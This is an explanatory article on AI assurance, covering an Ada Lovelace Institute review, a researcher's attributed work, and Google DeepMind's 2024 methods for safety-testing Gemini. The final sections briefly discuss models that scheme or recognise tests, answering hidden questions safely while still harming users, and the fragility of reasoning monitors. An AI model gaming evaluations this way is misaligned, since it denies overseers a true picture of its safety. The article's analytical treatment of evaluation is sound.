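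AI assurance means checking an AI system and showing others that they can trust it. The report, a desk review of research, guidance and draft laws, found no standard procedure for assessing risk and no common vocabulary. But most methods had the same five components: identifying risks, deciding which matter most, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and reporting the findings.

Each component involves a choice that can change the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute stressed the question "a risk to who?" The maker of an X-ray tool might worry most about a lawsuit, while a patient would worry most about a missed tumour. For monitoring, someone must decide how much a system has to change before it is assessed again. Since that is hard to define, many methods add a fixed date, as the NHS process did with its two-year review. Companies that assess themselves voluntarily also do not consistently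 publish the findings, or even say that they did an assessment.

The report contrasts Canada's scheme, where the project team ranks the risks, with the NHS process, where a panel does. The comparison needs some care because Canada's scheme was mandatory and already in use, while the NHS had a proposal and a trial without known results.

*AI assurance?* mainly concluded that assessing a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids it. Assessments need support from independent audits, oversight bodies, ethics committees, public registers and regulators with the capacity to act. This is a sensible answer to the objection that assessments are just paperwork, but the report is a literature review, so it can't show that the combination works. The healthcare study had acknowledged that the case for algorithmic impact assessments was mostly theoretical or borrowed from other fields, and *AI assurance?*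 did not test it in practice.

It also called for outside assessors from civil society, universities and business. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper by the Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, returned to outside assessment and made seven recommendations for policymakers. Brennan did not co-write it. By then the political mood had moved towards deregulation. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace: using market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reported the Institute's view that market incentives could professionalise AI assurance in place of formal regulation only if organisations created shared definitions and practices. *AI assurance?* had found that both were missing two years earlier.

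## What work on general-purpose AI can be traced to Brennan?

People also lacked a common vocabulary for newer AI systems. On 17 July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *What is a foundation model?*, a guide to terms for models such as GPT-4, which companies can use for many tasks and as a base for other products. The guide explains that a bank's model for predicting loan defaults can't also chat with customers. GPT-4 underpins a search chatbot, a language course and an assistant for blind people. A fault in the base model can therefore spread to every product that uses it. The guide also compares sharing a model through an API, which limits what outsiders can change, with releasing it openly for anyone to download and modify.

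Brennan had left four months earlier, the guide lists no author, and Brennan's staff page does not feature it. A few footnotes cite web pages that the researchers consulted in March 2023, so the reading may have begun before Brennan left, but most of the access dates are in June and July.

There is more evidence that the guide was written by Elliot Jones, who had contributed with Brennan to the report on inspecting social media. In an October paper on foundation models in the public sector, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) gave Jones as the contact for its work on the subject. *AI* (2023), a glossary from the Hartree Centre, a British computing research centre, credits Jones with a sentence that appears almost word for word in the guide. Neither proves that Jones wrote it. The Ada Lovelace Institute also features the guide on the staff page of an interim communications manager who did editorial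 and digital work, but this doesn't settle who wrote it either. No first-hand page credits Brennan, so the guide should not count as Brennan's.

### Is the Google DeepMind author the same person?

The Google DeepMind report of April 2024 lists a Jenny Brennan as a lead author, with Laura Weidinger and Joslyn Barnhart. No known profile or paper confirms that this is the Jenny Brennan who worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Brennan's staff page there lists no later employer, and the report has no author biographies.

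*Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), Google's March 2024 report on its first Gemma language models, lists a Jenny Brennan among the contributors. The match rests on name, field and timing. Brennan's entry in the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory* describes research on evaluating how algorithmic systems affect society, which is close to the subject of the 2024 report. If this is the same person, she moved to Google DeepMind within about a year of leaving the Institute.

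The Institute's researchers also knew people at the company. In the longer version of *Going public*, Groves and colleagues thank Rachel Foley and Antonia Paterson of Google DeepMind among their interviewees, and Brennan had helped with the interviews. Paterson's name comes directly before Brennan's in the author list of RecurrentGemma, a language model from April 2024. This evidence is circumstantial, since many people at the Institute would have had similar contacts, but it makes it less likely that two different people share Brennan's name. The identification is probable but unconfirmed.

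The Google DeepMind credits are easier to attribute to one person. Will Hawkins and Christina Butterfield, two co-authors of the April 2024 report, also appear with a Jenny Brennan on the August 2024 paper about the image generator Imagen 3. Two other co-authors, Ramona Comanescu and Oscar Chang, appear with a Jenny Brennan on the Gemma report. The April report's reference list also includes a "J. Brennan" among the hundreds of authors on the Gemini Team, though an initial is weaker evidence than a full name.

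These credits suggest that Brennan worked on several model releases, but they don't describe the work. *Gemma* lists twelve core contributors, then other contributors in alphabetical order, including Brennan. Only the report on safety testing gives Brennan a leading role.

There is no known record of a paper or job after 2024. A November 2025 copy of the bibliography dblp lists nothing later under the name Jenny Brennan, but it is incomplete, since it also omits the Gemma report. Model reports have become less useful for tracing individuals. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, credits more than 3,000 people in random order, so a name on the list would reveal almost nothing about what that person did.

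### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

In the April 2024 report, Weidinger and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind tested Gemini Ultra, the largest model in Google's first Gemini family. On the web page *Selected Research*, Weidinger calls the report an overview of what a comprehensive approach to safety evaluation may look like. Safety evaluation here means empirically testing a model for harmful behaviour, capabilities or effects.

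Anyone planning such tests has to decide when to run them. The report discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people understand a technology's effects best after it is in wide use, when it is hard to change. The same trade-off distinguishes the Institute's audits from its impact assessments. Google DeepMind's answer was to test at several points. Tests during training have to rely on early signs of harm, but their results can still shape the model. Testers can measure actual harm after launch, but by then there is less room to prevent it.

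The company decided what to test by predicting harms and monitoring real incidents. Prediction requires people who understand both the technology and how organisations and users might cause harm with it. Incidents then show which predictions were right and which harms nobody predicted. Experience with earlier models suggested that users would ask Gemini about medicine, employment and current affairs, so the testers paid particular attention to its answers on those topics.

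When the company's staff reviewed early models that could handle several kinds of content, they also found that they needed better ways to measure bias across combinations of text, images and video. One such test gives a model a photograph of a person and a question about the person's level of education. A photograph usually doesn't show this, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

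Weidinger and colleagues separate two purposes of testing. Development evaluations guide the people building the model, who can run them regularly to compare versions and fix problems. Assurance evaluations inform the decision whether to release it. The company runs these on the most critical safety categories, using prompts that the developers do not have.

### Why the prompts stay hidden

In a hypothetical example, a company is building a chatbot and wants it to stop recommending dangerous doses of medicine. The developers have 1,000 test questions, and the first version gives unsafe answers to 120 of them, or 12%. They study the failures, train the model on better answers and test it again. After three months, it fails 10 questions, or 1%.

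A separate team has 500 questions on the same subject that the developers have never seen. The first version failed 60 of these, also 12%, and the new version failed 45, or 9%.

The 95% confidence interval around that 9% is about 6.5% to 11.5%, so the small number of hidden questions can't explain the gap. The model has mostly learned to answer the developers' 1,000 questions. With only the development score, the company would have released it believing that one answer in 100 was unsafe, when the rate for new questions was closer to one in 11.

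This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Data contamination is a related problem that can arise without anyone optimizing for the test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if a test is online, the training data may include its questions and answers.

Tests therefore have a limited "shelf-life", in the report's words. In the invented case, the separate team could tell the developers that the model gives unsafe answers about children's doses. But if the team handed over all 45 failed questions, it would need new ones for the next release. Old questions may also stop testing the right rules if a company changes its safety policy.

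Google DeepMind also used red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and change their approach as the model responds. For example, a tester who gets a safe answer about a child's dose can ask again while pretending to be a nurse, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. The work can expose testers to disturbing material. The company's safeguards included pay at the living wage, limits on hours, special training and the right to opt out.

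### What a score can prove

A hidden test can still measure the wrong thing. The report uses two ideas from social science, internal validity (whether a measurement is accurate) and external validity (whether the result holds in other settings).

In the medicine example, internal validity would suffer if an automatic grader marked an answer as safe because it contained the words "ask a pharmacist", even though it also gave a dangerous dose. This is a practical worry because Google DeepMind used automated tools that imitated human graders to keep up with the number of tests. Language can also cause errors, since many harms depend on culture and testers can't always just translate English prompts.

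The test would have weaker external validity if it used short, clear questions while real patients sent long messages late at night. The Institute's sock puppets had a similar weakness. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using a wide range of prompts, basing some on how customers use existing products where privacy policies allow it, or recruiting users who agree to share their data.

Even realistic prompts show only the model's output. To learn whether people believe a false answer, testers have to run experiments with people. Effects on jobs or the environment require still broader studies. The report calls for more of both kinds of research and acknowledges that existing methods often examine the model in isolation.

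### Everyday harms and extreme risks

Researchers who study harms such as bias and privacy violations often work separately from those who study extreme risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. Weidinger and colleagues argue for testing both within one framework, because the methods, equipment and institutions largely overlap.

The argument is convincing for methods, since hidden prompts are useful and graders need checking whether the unsafe answer is a racist joke or instructions for growing a pathogen. It is less convincing for deciding what counts as a pass. A failure rate across ordinary conversations is informative for biased answers, but even one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon may be too many, so testers need to know what a determined expert could extract. The report partly allows for this by combining stress tests with tests of expected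 use. But a shared framework can't settle how much staff time each risk deserves, and the report does not say how Google DeepMind divided its staff's time.

### The company as its own examiner

The report's main weakness is that all nineteen authors worked for Google DeepMind or Google Research and were describing their employer's tests. It explains how the company organised its testing, but gives no failure rates or pass marks for Gemini and no example of a result that delayed a release.

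The assurance testers were at "arm's-length" from the developers, but both groups answered to the same company. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, reviewed work on ethical and safety grounds. Before the first Gemini release, the council met to learn how to interpret the assurance results. This was sensible, since a score is of little use to people who don't know what it measures, but an internal council is a weak substitute for an independent forum.

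Google DeepMind also brought in outside testers. The report neither names them nor publishes their findings, but says they provided insights that would have been hard to get otherwise. It discusses the practical difficulties more openly. Outside testers need access before launch, computing power and help from the company's engineers, so they depend on the company they are examining. Auditors under the Digital Services Act have a similar problem.

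Weidinger and colleagues want scientists to examine evaluation methods, but publishing the prompts would spoil the tests. They suggest systems that let a third party check a benchmark without showing its contents to developers. Until such systems are common, outsiders mostly have to trust that the hidden prompts are good.

The Ada Lovelace Institute took up these problems from the outside after Brennan left. Its *Evaluation of foundation models* describes a project on the limits of evaluations and on who in the supply chain should have to run them. It observed that private labs were largely leading the development of evaluation methods. The project led to the publication *Under the radar?*, which Brennan's staff page does not feature.

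### What has changed since 2024

The report describes practice in early 2024, and outside involvement has grown since. At the time, Google DeepMind said it had given the UK and US AI Safety Institutes overviews of its methods. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had been working with the UK body since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models.

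In December 2025, Isaac and Larter announced a new memorandum of understanding under which the two organisations would also do research together. The company would share models, data and ideas, and the two organisations would publish joint reports. Subjects of the joint research include ways to monitor a model's reasoning and the harm a model can do to someone's wellbeing while following instructions correctly. Isaac and Larter also named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside testers of Google's models, including Gemini 3. The announcement is more open than the 2024 report, but it contains no test results, and the company's cooperation was voluntary.

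Outsiders have begun to examine Google DeepMind's reasoning as well as its models. The company published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, about whether a model is capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. Publishing the argument lets reviewers challenge it, which they couldn't do if the company had only said that the model passed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the safety case to try out an external review process in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They thanked the company for publishing it and for clarifying its main claim before they started.

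Google's own statements have changed less. In its yearly update on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes its process as "fully embedded" in research and product development. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) promises these models the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini. These evaluations matter more for Gemma because its weights are open, so Google can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

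Some recent models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested, a problem that the 2024 report does not discuss. Hidden prompts protect against a model that has already seen the questions, but not against one that recognises the test. In the invented example, such a model could answer all 500 hidden questions safely and still give a patient a dangerous dose.

Testers can sometimes catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is one of the subjects of Google DeepMind's joint research with the UK institute. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an earlier collaboration that Isaac and Larter mention, calls this opportunity "fragile" in its subtitle. Testers can use it only while models write out their reasoning.
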